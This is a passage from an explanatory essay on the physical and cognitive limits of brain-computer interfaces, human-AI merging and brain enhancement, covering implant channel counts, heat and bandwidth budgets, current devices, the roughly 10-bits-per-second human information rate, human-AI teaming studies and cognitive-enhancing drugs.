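The answer is very different if we use Carlsmith's estimates instead of the simulation. The figures below keep the factor of 3 and are based on the efficiency of Rubin chips at 1,800 watts, not counting the power used by cooling or other equipment.

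| Basis for one brain's computing | Power to surpass one person | Power to surpass 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain simulation | 9.7 × 10^14 watts | 7.8 × 10^24 watts |
| 10^17 FLOP/s, 16-bit | 140 kilowatts | 1.1 × 10^15 watts |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, 16-bit | 1.4 kilowatts | 11 terawatts |
| 10^15 FLOP/s, 4-bit | 155 watts | 1.2 terawatts |

Energy would not prevent a machine from surpassing one person on any of Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power, since even the highest would require only 140 kilowatts, less than a single rack of Rubin chips uses. Surpassing all of humanity at once would take between a third and three times the world's present electricity on the central estimate. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP/s, it would take about 300 times the world's present electricity, and the waste heat would noticeably warm the planet unless chips became more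 efficient first.

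## What limits a brain implant: channels, heat and tissue

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. An implanted one has to fit inside the head and can safely warm the surrounding tissue by only one or two degrees. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 channels, or separate recording sites, for a brain of about 10^11 neurons.

### From neuron to computer

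A firing neuron briefly changes the voltage of the fluid around it. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) puts this change at 0.1 to 1 millivolts beside the cell, against background noise of 0.01 to 0.02 millivolts. An electrode picks up the signal, an amplifier strengthens it, and a digitizer measures the voltage, for example 20,000 times a second with 10 bits of precision. A detection circuit marks each moment when the voltage crosses a threshold, which usually means a nearby neuron has fired. A radio or cable carries the results out of the head, and a decoder, a program trained on the person's own neural activity, turns them into cursor movements or words.

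For control to feel natural, the whole sequence should take less than about 50 milliseconds, and ideally less than 10 (Sen, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026, *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces*).

Decoders also need regular recalibration, in which the user again shows the computer what each pattern of activity means. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, reports that Neuralink has collected more than 50,000 hours of neural recordings from its trial participants, most of which nobody had labeled in detail. The company now uses these recordings. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, reports that its decoders stay accurate for longer than before.

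### Writing to the brain

To stimulate the brain, a computer chooses a pattern, a radio link carries the commands into the head, and electrodes deliver pulses of current. Each pulse comes with an equal one in the opposite direction so that charge doesn't build up and damage the tissue.

Stimulation is coarser than recording because current spreads through the fluid between cells and excites many neurons at once, including axons that only pass through the area. Stimulators therefore have few electrodes. Sen and colleagues list 12 to 22 electrodes for cochlear implants, which restore hearing by stimulating a nerve of about 30,000 fibers, and 4 to 8 on each lead of the deep brain stimulators that treat Parkinson's disease. Most such devices need no more than a few kilobits of commands per second.

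Implants that restore vision need more stimulation sites. PRIMA, a retinal implant from the California company Science Corporation, has 378 light-powered pixels on a chip two millimeters wide. A trial published in 2025 tested it in people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. It improved the eyesight of 26 of the 32 people tested after a year. Neuralink plans a trial of an implant that would stimulate the brain's visual areas directly.

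### How far away an electrode can detect a neuron

A neuron's signal fades quickly with distance. Marblestone and colleagues modeled it as an exponential decay, which gives a maximum detection distance of

r = r₀ ln(S),

where r₀ is about 28 micrometers and S is the signal right beside the cell divided by the noise. With an S of 100, the distance is about 130 micrometers, slightly more than the thickness of a sheet of paper. Making the electrode ten times less noisy would extend it only to about 190 micrometers. Experiments agree with the model, as silicon probes have detected few neurons beyond 100 micrometers and none beyond 160.

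In mouse cortex, a sphere with a radius of 130 micrometers contains about 800 neurons, but one electrode cannot distinguish them all. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that the electrode's voltage can carry at most 40,000 bits per second about the 400 outermost neurons. Reporting the activity of each of those neurons every millisecond would take 400,000 bits per second. Compression could bring that rate just under the limit, but only with a perfect method for separating the neurons' signals.

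One estimate of the practical limit is around 100 neurons per electrode. Simulations suggested that existing software might separate the signals of 5 to 10, and electrodes implanted for long periods recorded an average of between one and two. At ten neurons per channel, 100 million channels would cover about 1% of the neurons in a human brain.

### Displaced and scarred tissue

Nobody knows how much material a brain can hold without harm. Marblestone and colleagues assumed a limit of 1% of brain volume and called this a first guess. In the experiments they cite, researchers put 96 electrodes into rats and 704 into monkeys without apparent loss of function, but the electrodes displaced less than 0.1% of the rat brain and less than 0.01% of the monkey brain.

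For N wires of radius r and average length L in a brain of volume V, the assumption gives

πr²LN < 0.01V.

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimeters. If 100 million wires average two centimeters in length, each must be thinner than 2.8 micrometers for them to take up less than 1% of that volume. The wires in the animal experiments were 50 micrometers thick, and 100 million of those would take up more than three times the volume of the brain.

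Chip makers can print wires thin enough, but inserting them into the brain is harder. Pushing a 50-micrometer electrode into rat cortex takes about a millinewton of force, and a tungsten wire two millimeters long and 10 micrometers thick would buckle at roughly that force. Neuralink uses a surgical robot to insert its flexible threads. The wires also have to avoid blood vessels, because blocking many capillaries could cause a stroke. The brain has a capillary about every 73 micrometers.

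After surgery, support cells called glia form a scar around the electrode. If the scar pushes neurons 50 micrometers farther away, the decay formula implies their signals fall to about a sixth of their former strength. The damage depends on the electrode's design. Arrays with recording sites only at their tips lasted up to 18 months in primates, while arrays with sites along the shaft lasted up to four months in rats.

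### How much heat the brain can absorb

Blood carries heat away from the brain. Using measured rates of blood flow, Marblestone and colleagues calculated that 40 milliwatts of extra heat would warm a half-gram mouse brain by 2°C, the most they thought tissue could take for hours without severe damage. At that rate, about 0.04 watts per gram per degree, it would take about 50 watts, spread evenly, to warm a human brain by 1°C.

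An implant concentrates its heat in one place, so the limit for a single device is much lower. Sen and colleagues limit warming to 1°C, which allows about 70 milliwatts for a device of a few cubic centimeters. They halve this for safety and give about a third of the remainder, roughly 10 milliwatts, to the radio.

That budget constrains the N1. Its channels produce about 200 million bits per second, but its Bluetooth radio uses around 10 nanojoules per bit, so 10 milliwatts can send only about one million bits per second. Neuralink challenged programmers to compress the data 200-fold without loss. According to Sen and colleagues, later analysis put the limit of lossless compression at less than tenfold, because much of the recording is random noise. The implant therefore has to discard most of what it records, including details of each spike's shape that help identify the type of cell.

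### From 1,000 channels to 100 million

More efficient radios would help. If each channel takes 20,000 measurements a second at 10 bits each, 1,000 channels produce 2 × 10^8 bits per second and 100 million produce 2 × 10^13. A radio that uses 10 picojoules per bit, a thousandth of what Bluetooth uses, would need 2 milliwatts to transmit the data from 1,000 channels, but 200 watts for 100 million. Even if the heat were spread uniformly through the brain, 200 watts would warm it by about 4°C.

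No single radio link could carry that much data anyway. Sending R bits per second over a range of frequencies B requires a power of at least

P = kTB(2^(R/B) − 1),

even if the signal loses no strength on the way. Ultra-wideband radios, the fastest type in implant research, use frequencies between 3.1 and 10.6 gigahertz, so B is at most 7.5 gigahertz. For 2 × 10^13 bits per second, the term in brackets is about 10^800. The data would need many separate links or an optical one. A cable could carry it for about 2 watts, at 0.1 picojoules per bit, but a cable through the skin lets in infection.

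Sending only the spikes reduces the radio's power use to a manageable level. Identifying one of 100 million channels takes 27 bits. If each channel detects one spike a second, the implant sends 2.7 × 10^9 bits per second, about 7,400 times less than the raw data, and the radio uses 27 milliwatts. Sen and colleagues list a 2025 laboratory transmitter that came close to this rate, sending 2.54 × 10^9 bits per second through three millimeters of beef skin at 1.22 picojoules per bit. But about one bit in a thousand arrived wrong, and they recommend an error rate of one in a billion for compressed data.

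The amplifiers are harder to economize on, because they have to run all the time to catch the spikes. An amplifier's minimum power is

P = (π/2) × (4kT/V²) × (kT/q) × B × U,

where V is the noise it adds, q is the charge of an electron, B is now the range of frequencies it amplifies and U is its supply voltage. With 10 microvolts of noise, 10 kilohertz and 1 volt, the minimum is about 0.06 microwatts per channel. Real amplifiers need 6 to 10 times more. A tiny wireless implant that Marblestone and colleagues cite used 2.5 microwatts per channel in all.

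| | 1,000 channels | 100 million channels |
|---|---|---|
| Sending raw data, 10 picojoules per bit | 2 milliwatts | 200 watts |
| Sending only spikes, 10 picojoules per bit | 0.0001 milliwatts | 0.027 watts |
| Amplifiers, theoretical minimum | 0.06 milliwatts | 6 watts |
| Recording electronics at 2.5 microwatts per channel | 2.5 milliwatts | 250 watts |

At 2.5 microwatts per channel, a compact implant would reach its 70-milliwatt power limit with 28,000 channels. Spreading the electronics through the brain would allow many more, but electronics dissipating 250 watts would still warm the brain by about 5°C.

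Noisier amplifiers could use much less power, since the minimum power falls with the square of the noise. With ten times as much noise, 100 million amplifiers would need at least 0.06 watts instead of 6. The strongest signals would be detectable from only about 64 micrometers away instead of 130, which matters less when electrodes are closely spaced. But neurons with weaker signals would become undetectable, and the rest would be harder to tell apart.

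### Devices in late 2026

Clinical implants are far from these channel counts. Most of the figures below come from Sen and colleagues.

| Device | Location | Channels | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | Threads in the cortex | 1,024 | Cursor, robotic arm, speech | More than 30 participants |
| Paradromics Connexus | Electrodes in the cortex | 421 | Speech, device control | First participant in 2025 |
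| Blackrock NeuroPort | Electrodes in the cortex | 96 to 192 | Movement research | Long-running trials |
| Precision Layer 7-T | Surface of the brain | 1,024 to 4,096 | Brain mapping, movement and speech | US clearance in 2025 |
| Synchron Switch | Vein beside the brain | 16 | Simple commands | Early trial met its goal in 2024 |
| Neuracle NEO | Outside the brain's outer membrane | 8 | Movement | Approved in China in 2026 |

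Less invasive devices generally collect less information. Surgeons can deliver Synchron's electrodes through a blood vessel without opening the skull, but these record only tens of kilobits per second. Electrodes inside the cortex need a data rate 100 to 1,000 times higher. Precision's electrodes lie on the brain without piercing it, and wires carry their signals to a receiver outside the skull, where heat is less of a problem.

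China's NEO is reportedly the first invasive brain-computer interface with commercial approval. NeuroXess, a Chinese company, has begun human tests of a flexible array that lies on the brain's surface.

In November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved LINK, which the company called the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is the large, late-stage study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the body, may be eligible. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental and that the company did not say how many people would take part. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* also lists an active trial of decoding words from brain activity.

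A chip can have more recording sites than working channels. BISC, a chip announced in 2025 by the company Kampto, has 65,536 recording sites but can read only 1,024 of them at a time. It sends about 108 million bits per second, roughly a hundred times as much as the N1's radio.

### How fast people can communicate

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, after subtracting errors. On a grid of N squares, a common formula is

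bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / time.

Neuralink's record is 11.32 bits per second, as Antipov reported in October 2026. On a grid of 900 squares, that would take about 1.15 more correct clicks than wrong ones per second. The record doesn't show whether a faster link would make anyone cleverer.

Speech decoders have improved more in accuracy than in speed. In 2023, a Stanford team reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but 23.8% of the words were wrong. That year a team at the University of California, San Francisco, using electrodes on the brain's surface, reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and an error rate of about 25%. Ordinary conversation runs at around 160 words a minute.

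The best long-term result comes from the University of California, Davis. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has ALS, used his implant independently for two years and could work full time. He communicated at about 56 words a minute, according to the team's 2025 preprint. The 99% accuracy comes from tests in which he tried to say words shown on a screen. In everyday use, he rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

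Harrell's implant has 256 electrodes, a quarter as many as the N1, so good results also depend on where the electrodes are and how well the decoder works. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that its first participant had used Connexus to speak in real time, including on a phone call with her grandchildren, and to choose her own words instead of copying prompts.

### How long 100 million channels would take

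In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording examined 56 studies from five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years. They expected researchers to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. Musacchio judges in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) that this prediction has largely held.

Later estimates of the doubling time range from 3.6 to about seven years. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives about seven. According to xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), Stevenson had updated his estimate to six years, and a curve that allows growth to accelerate gave 3.6. Stevenson then tried similar models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years. The shorter estimates depend partly on statistical methods that give more weight to the largest recent recordings.

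Going from 1,000 channels to 100 million takes 16.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|
| 7.4 years | 123 years |
| 6 years | 100 years |
| 4.5 years | 75 years |
| 3.6 years | 60 years |
| 2 years | 33 years |

The last row is xcorr's approximate rate for optical imaging, which benefits from cheap sensors developed for phones and telecommunications. These rates are for neurons recorded in research, mostly in animals, where scientists can use methods that nobody would allow in a healthy person. A human implant also has to pass safety trials and last for years, so its channel count could grow more slowly.

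### Alternatives to wires

Optical imaging has recorded about a million cortical neurons in mice, compared with several thousand for electrodes (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Researchers alter the neurons so they glow when calcium rises inside them, which happens after a spike. But calcium changes slowly, and brain tissue scatters visible light within a few hundred micrometers.

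Infrared laser pulses reach more than a millimeter into brain tissue but release too much heat. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that one pulse per neuron every millisecond would put about 10 watts into a mouse brain, 250 times its heat limit. Much brighter markers could cut this to about 0.1 watts, which is still too much for continuous use.

Ultrasound travels through tissue more easily than radio waves do. At 10 megahertz its wavelength is only 150 micrometers, so many transmitters could work side by side without interfering, whereas radio transmitters would have to be centimeters apart. Engineers have built "neural dust," implants that draw power from ultrasound and send data by changing how they reflect it. The smallest complete implant has a volume of 0.065 cubic millimeters. A hundred million of these would fill more than five brains, and to meet the 1% limit they would have to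 be about 500 times smaller. The skull also blocks about 97% of the ultrasound's power, so the external transmitter might need a relay beneath the bone.

Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with funding from OpenAI, wants to avoid putting electrodes in the brain by combining ultrasound with engineered molecules that respond to neural activity. Mikhail Shapiro, one of its founders, co-wrote Marblestone's 2013 paper. According to that paper, picking out single cells takes ultrasound of around 100 megahertz, which loses 99.999% of its power in one centimeter of brain tissue. Ultrasound of 10 megahertz penetrates much better, but at the density of neurons in a mouse brain, a cube one wavelength wide contains about 300 of them. The method may therefore be better at following small groups of cells than single ones.

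Molecules inside each neuron could also record its activity. In one proposal, an enzyme copies a known strand of DNA and makes more mistakes when the neuron is active, so the pattern of mistakes shows when the neuron was active. This would need no wires and could cover every neuron at once. But researchers would have to extract and sequence the DNA afterwards, so the method would not work for live communication with a computer.

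Science Corporation is working on an implant that carries living neurons on its surface. The neurons grow into the brain and form synapses with the cells there, so the connections displace little tissue and can reach cells that no electrode touches. They can also carry signals in both directions with the precision of ordinary synapses, which electrical stimulation cannot match. The chip must still read or stimulate each of its own neurons, so the heat from its electronics limits the number of channels. However, engineers can put those electronics outside the brain tissue, where cooling is easier.

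## Whether linking a brain to a computer raises its ability

Even an implant with 100 million channels would make people more capable only if their connection to computers is what limits them now. Most people who want to merge with AI assume that it is.

### The case for merging

Elon Musk has said that the purpose of Neuralink, which he co-founded, is to build an interface fast enough to make people "symbiotic with AI." He considers fingers too slow for communicating with a computer. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying in 2018, "We have a bandwidth problem." The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument in September 2026, when he joined Subsense, a startup whose interface relies on inhaled nanoparticles. According to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026), he described smartphones as a barrier slowing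 people's access to AI.

Merge Labs, the ultrasound company that OpenAI helped to fund, aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience," according to OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, Merge Labs co-founder Alex Blania said that a device to help people think and create with AI matters as much as human-level AI itself. He expects the work to take many years.

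A more ambitious proposal is to extend the cortex with an artificial neural network. Electrodes would read the activity of some neurons, the network would learn to predict what those neurons do next, and other electrodes would write its predictions back into the brain. If the brain learned to rely on these signals, part of a person's thinking could run at the speed of a chip.

### Ten bits per second

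Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, calculated how much information people use when they act. They counted only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses, and ignored others, such as how hard the typist presses it.

A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

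2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

Memory contests test whether people are limited by the speed of their fingers. In Speed Cards, a contestant studies a shuffled deck and recalls its order five minutes after first seeing it. A deck has 52!, or about 2^226, possible orders, so a contestant who memorizes one takes in about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied the deck for 12.74 seconds.

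| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing 120 words | 600 bits | 60 seconds | 10 |
| Following 160 spoken words | 800 bits | 60 seconds | 13 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorizing 1s and 0s | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

The senses take in far more information than people act on. A single cone, one of the eye's color-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion. People therefore act on roughly one bit in every 100 million that reaches them. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, that neither the fingers nor the voice can be the main bottleneck, because perception without any movement runs at about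 the same rate as tasks that require movement.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second and could use a telephone instead. Neuralink's record for cursor control, 11.32 bits per second, is already at about that rate. Casey Harrell, the UC Davis participant, communicates at 56 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second at one bit per character. That is a great gain for Harrell, who had lost his speech, but anyone who can talk can already communicate faster.

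### How firm the figure is

The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's own list includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 30 to 50 for recognizing objects, and 39 for speech. The speech figure depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), a paper on human and animal communication, cites 39 bits per second for sounds and about 13 for words.

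Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether there is one fixed limit. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied the uncertainty and duration of a set of images, and estimated that people can direct their attention at a rate of only 3 to 4 bits per second. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) studied people following a moving target. They separated predictable movements from surprises that people had to correct for, and found that the rate of correction rose with the difficulty of the task. People may therefore often work below their maximum because effort is unpleasant. These differences are tiny compared with a factor of 100 million, but a device that raised someone's rate even fivefold would be remarkable.

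Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate," he said. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes the Connexus implant, defended fast interfaces in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He calculated that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions and measured 10 times a second. This overstates the information, because each posture is largely predictable from the last.

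His better argument is about experience. He imagines a game in which a player throws a ball into the left hoop after seeing a cat and the right hoop after seeing a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, but the throw takes continuous coordination of eyes and muscles, and that coordination makes the game fun. A blind person who wants to see their children's faces will not be satisfied with a spoken description.

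Paradromics has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is a good reason to build better implants for people who have lost sight or movement. It does not support Musk's claim that a faster link would make healthy people more capable. Angle himself thinks extra sensory input is unlikely to speed up thinking.

An implant may need many electrodes even if its user makes decisions at a low rate. Similarly, a camera needs many pixels to read a license plate, even though the number on it amounts to a few dozen bits.

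The larger gap in Zheng and Meister's case is that they measured only what enters and leaves a mind, not how much happens in between. A mathematician who thinks for a day and writes down one line has a tiny output, and a faster way to write the line would save almost no time. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that every measurement so far used a natural body, so people could still have a faster internal stream of thought that an implant might reach. He doubts that it is much faster, because brains evolved to control bodies. Mammal brains differ several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies, perhaps because muscles work at similar speeds across species.

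Jiang also notes that brain activity is not yet a message, since someone about to speak may have several words half prepared and reject most of them. A decoder that could read them all would still have to wait for the person to choose one. Good prediction can reduce the number of choices, as autocomplete does on a phone, so he expects better implants to bring substantial gains early on and much smaller ones later.

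### Getting knowledge into a brain

A computer can already send people more than they can absorb. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the retina transmits nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, which then has to interpret the data. If an implant delivered raw data to the visual cortex, the brain would still have to interpret it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence. They write that people already get information from the internet through screens. To improve on reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from understanding the "data format" in which the brain stores them.

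Brains probably have no common format for storing knowledge. Computers can exchange a file because their designers agreed on what each bit means, but two people who know the same facts about Paris learned them in different circumstances and store them in different synapses. People can still share knowledge through language because each listener translates the words into their own connections, though this takes time. An implant that skipped this step would first have to learn how one particular brain represents Paris and everything related to it.

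Physical skills are harder still to transfer. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, sense of touch and habits of correcting mistakes, all of which developed together through practice. Stimulation might make practice more effective but could not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly into the brain.

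Yudkowsky and Soares add that partial success could backfire. If neuroscientists began to decode how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the discovery before anyone had built a working implant.

### Adding to the brain's own machinery

Some proposals would avoid these problems by improving how the brain works internally, through more memory, more connections or a link to another brain.

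More storage would probably not help. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's 10^14 synapses could hold about 50 terabytes. A person who absorbed 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. That intake figure assumes that people learn nothing substantial outside their conscious attention, but even if it were a thousand times too low, the brain would still have room. Working memory, the handful of items a person can keep in mind at once, is a more likely bottleneck. Paper and screens already extend it, although looking something up interrupts a train of thought. An implant could do better only if it kept extra items active inside the brain, which again requires knowing how that brain represents them.

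Researchers have built devices that help the brain form memories. In 2011 Theodore Berger and colleagues trained rats to remember which lever they had pressed and recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for new memories. They used the recordings to build a computer model that predicted activity in one part of the hippocampus from activity in the part before it. Electrical stimulation based on the model restored much of the rats' performance when a drug disrupted the hippocampus, and it also improved memory in rats that had not received the drug.

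Robert Hampson and colleagues reported a human version in 2018, using volunteers with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. Stimulation patterned on each person's successful memories improved their recall of pictures by about 35%. Epilepsy often impairs memory, so the device may have repaired a deficit and might do less for a healthy person. The stimulation strengthened memories of pictures the volunteers had seen in the ordinary way and did not insert new knowledge.

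Burke Rosen and Eric Halgren estimated in 2022 that a typical pair of cortical areas in the same hemisphere shares only about 6,200 axons. A device that added a connection within a brain could therefore roughly match that number with a few thousand channels at each end. But an electrode stimulates whatever lies nearby, whereas natural axons end on particular cells and adjust their synapses over years. Nobody knows which extra connections would make someone cleverer, and badly chosen ones could cause seizures.

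Links between brains have so far carried very little information. In BrainNet, a 2019 experiment at the University of Washington, two people watched a game like Tetris and signaled whether to rotate a falling block. Scalp electrodes picked up their signals, and a magnetic pulse made a third person, who could not see the whole game, perceive a flash for "rotate." The groups chose correctly 81% of the time. At that accuracy, a yes-or-no choice conveys about 0.3 bits, far less than saying "yes" aloud. About 200 million axons join the brain's two hemispheres, which shows that a much wider link can work. But the hemispheres grew together from before birth, while two adults would have to learn each other's signals from the beginning.

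The hardest question about an artificial extension of the cortex is what to train it on. An implant with 1,024 channels that records ten times a second whether each channel is active produces about 10,000 bits per second. At that rate, matching the 570 gigabytes of text used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would take 14 years of recording from one person. Neuralink's 50,000 hours, pooled across participants, would be about 40% of that, although no two participants' electrodes record the same neurons.

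Even with enough data, a network that predicted the brain's activity perfectly would supply only what the brain was about to do anyway, though perhaps sooner. To produce better thoughts, it would have to depart from the recordings, and engineers could then no longer use them to check whether it was right. They could reward the network when the person solved a problem, but each problem would provide only a few bits of feedback.

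The brain may not be short of neurons. Zheng and Meister point out that AlexNet, an early image-recognition network with 650,000 artificial neurons, would correspond to a few square millimeters of cortex. The cortex has room for many such networks, yet people pursue one train of thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Nobody has found what limits them to this, so engineers cannot yet tell whether artificial cortex would ease that limit or only add capacity elsewhere.

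### What the person adds

A person linked to an AI could accomplish more than either a person or an older AI alone. But if the AI does most of the task, the combined system's ability is a poor measure of the person's.

Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, and an AI could take over all but one hour of judgment. If the AI works 100 times faster than a person, its share takes 5.4 minutes and the whole project takes just over 65 minutes. Now suppose the person spends half of that hour reading and typing, and an ideal implant eliminates all of it. The project then takes about 35 minutes. A faster AI would hardly shorten this, because the person's work takes up 30 of those minutes. An AI that could also do the person's part would finish the project in 6 minutes.

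People can also make the results worse. Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 questions in every 100, and the AI will be right about 19 of them and the person about 4. If they settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, their combined accuracy would be 87.5%, lower than the AI's alone. The person improves the result only by recognizing which few answers to overrule. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, the person can correct fewer than one answer in 100.

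Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person and to do worse when it was the AI. They also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

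A trial with 50 doctors, published by Ethan Goh and colleagues in 2024, suggests that a faster link would not solve this problem. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, and those who used only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 could read its answers on a screen in seconds, but they did not know when to trust them.

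In chess, adding a person to a computer became less of an advantage as the programs improved. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at deciding which positions to examine and which program's analysis to trust. Today's programs are far stronger and leave a person little to correct. Top-level correspondence games, in which players may consult them, nearly always end in draws.

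People still contribute when they know something the AI does not, such as what they want. A patient choosing between a treatment that prolongs life and one that reduces pain conveys a single bit, which the AI cannot work out from medical knowledge. Ten bits per second is more than enough to communicate such a choice. Understanding the options takes much longer. At 45 characters a second, near the top of the normal range, a report of 500,000 characters takes about three hours to read. An AI that wrote a clear and honest summary would save the patient more reading time than an implant would.

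## Improving the brain itself: drugs, stimulation and genes

Implants add connections to a brain that otherwise works as before, whereas drugs, stimulation and genetic changes would alter the thinking itself. How much these could improve it depends partly on how close human brains already are to the limits of what neurons can do.

### How large a brain can usefully grow

In *Evolution of the human brain*, Hofman (2014) calculated that a primate brain would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimeters, two to three times the present human size. Further growth would make it less efficient, mainly because of wiring. If each of U units connected to every other, the brain would need U(U − 1) connections, or 90 for 10 units and 9,900 for 100.

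Real brains avoid this by linking each unit to only some of the others, but their white matter still grows faster than the rest of the brain. Among monkeys, apes and humans, gray matter, which contains the cell bodies and local circuits, grows almost in proportion to brain volume, while white matter grows as volume to the power of 1.24. Doubling a brain's size therefore multiplies its gray matter by 1.98 and its white matter by 2.36. Hofman estimates that white matter makes up about a third of the human brain, though other researchers put it at half. He predicts that it would fill half of a 3,000-cubic-centimeter brain.

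Thicker axons carry signals faster, which could make up for the longer distances, but they also take up room. In local circuits, where axons have no fatty sheath, thickening them increases the delay. If axons fill the available space, doubling their width spreads the neurons twice as far apart, while signals travel only about 1.4 times as fast. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* assumes that such circuits can tolerate about a millisecond of delay, which would limit a network in which every neuron can reach every other to about the size of a cortical column, a cluster of some thousands of neurons.

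Folding the cortex shortens its connections, but the more folds there are, the narrower each must be, and every fiber to or from a fold must pass through the opening at its base. Hofman cites a calculation that the total area of these openings would peak in a brain of 2,800 cubic centimeters.

Blood cools the brain and could flow faster, and Hofman concludes that heat and energy alone would not limit brain size until the brain reached at least ten times its present volume. He also thinks the width of the birth canal is unlikely to limit brain size, because large-brained primates do much of their growing after birth.

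### Differences among people

Living people differ greatly in ability without coming near any of these limits. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 740 scores above 145. Those high scorers have brains of roughly ordinary size that use ordinary amounts of energy. A 2015 meta-analysis of 88 studies by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Birds show even more clearly that the brain's organization matters. *Biology, geometry and information* points out that their brains are much smaller than those of mammals but can support comparable intelligence.

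There should therefore be room to raise most people's ability a long way, though an IQ of 145 does not make neurons fire faster. It is hard to know what to change. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) cites Algernon's law, the principle that if a simple change to the brain made people cleverer with no drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. Exceptions are possible where people have resources that their ancestors lacked, such as plentiful food, or would accept a tradeoff that natural selection works against, such as having fewer children. A pill that slightly shifts the balance of the brain's chemical messengers is unlikely to be an exception.

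### Drugs

Trials in healthy adults fit that expectation. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined the results of placebo-controlled trials and found that methylphenidate, the attention-deficit drug sold as Ritalin, improved performance by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. With that improvement, the average person on the drug does better than 58% of people on a placebo. The same improvement on a whole IQ test would be about three points, and it would last only as long as the drug's effects. Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for excessive sleepiness, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations, and amphetamine had no reliable effect.

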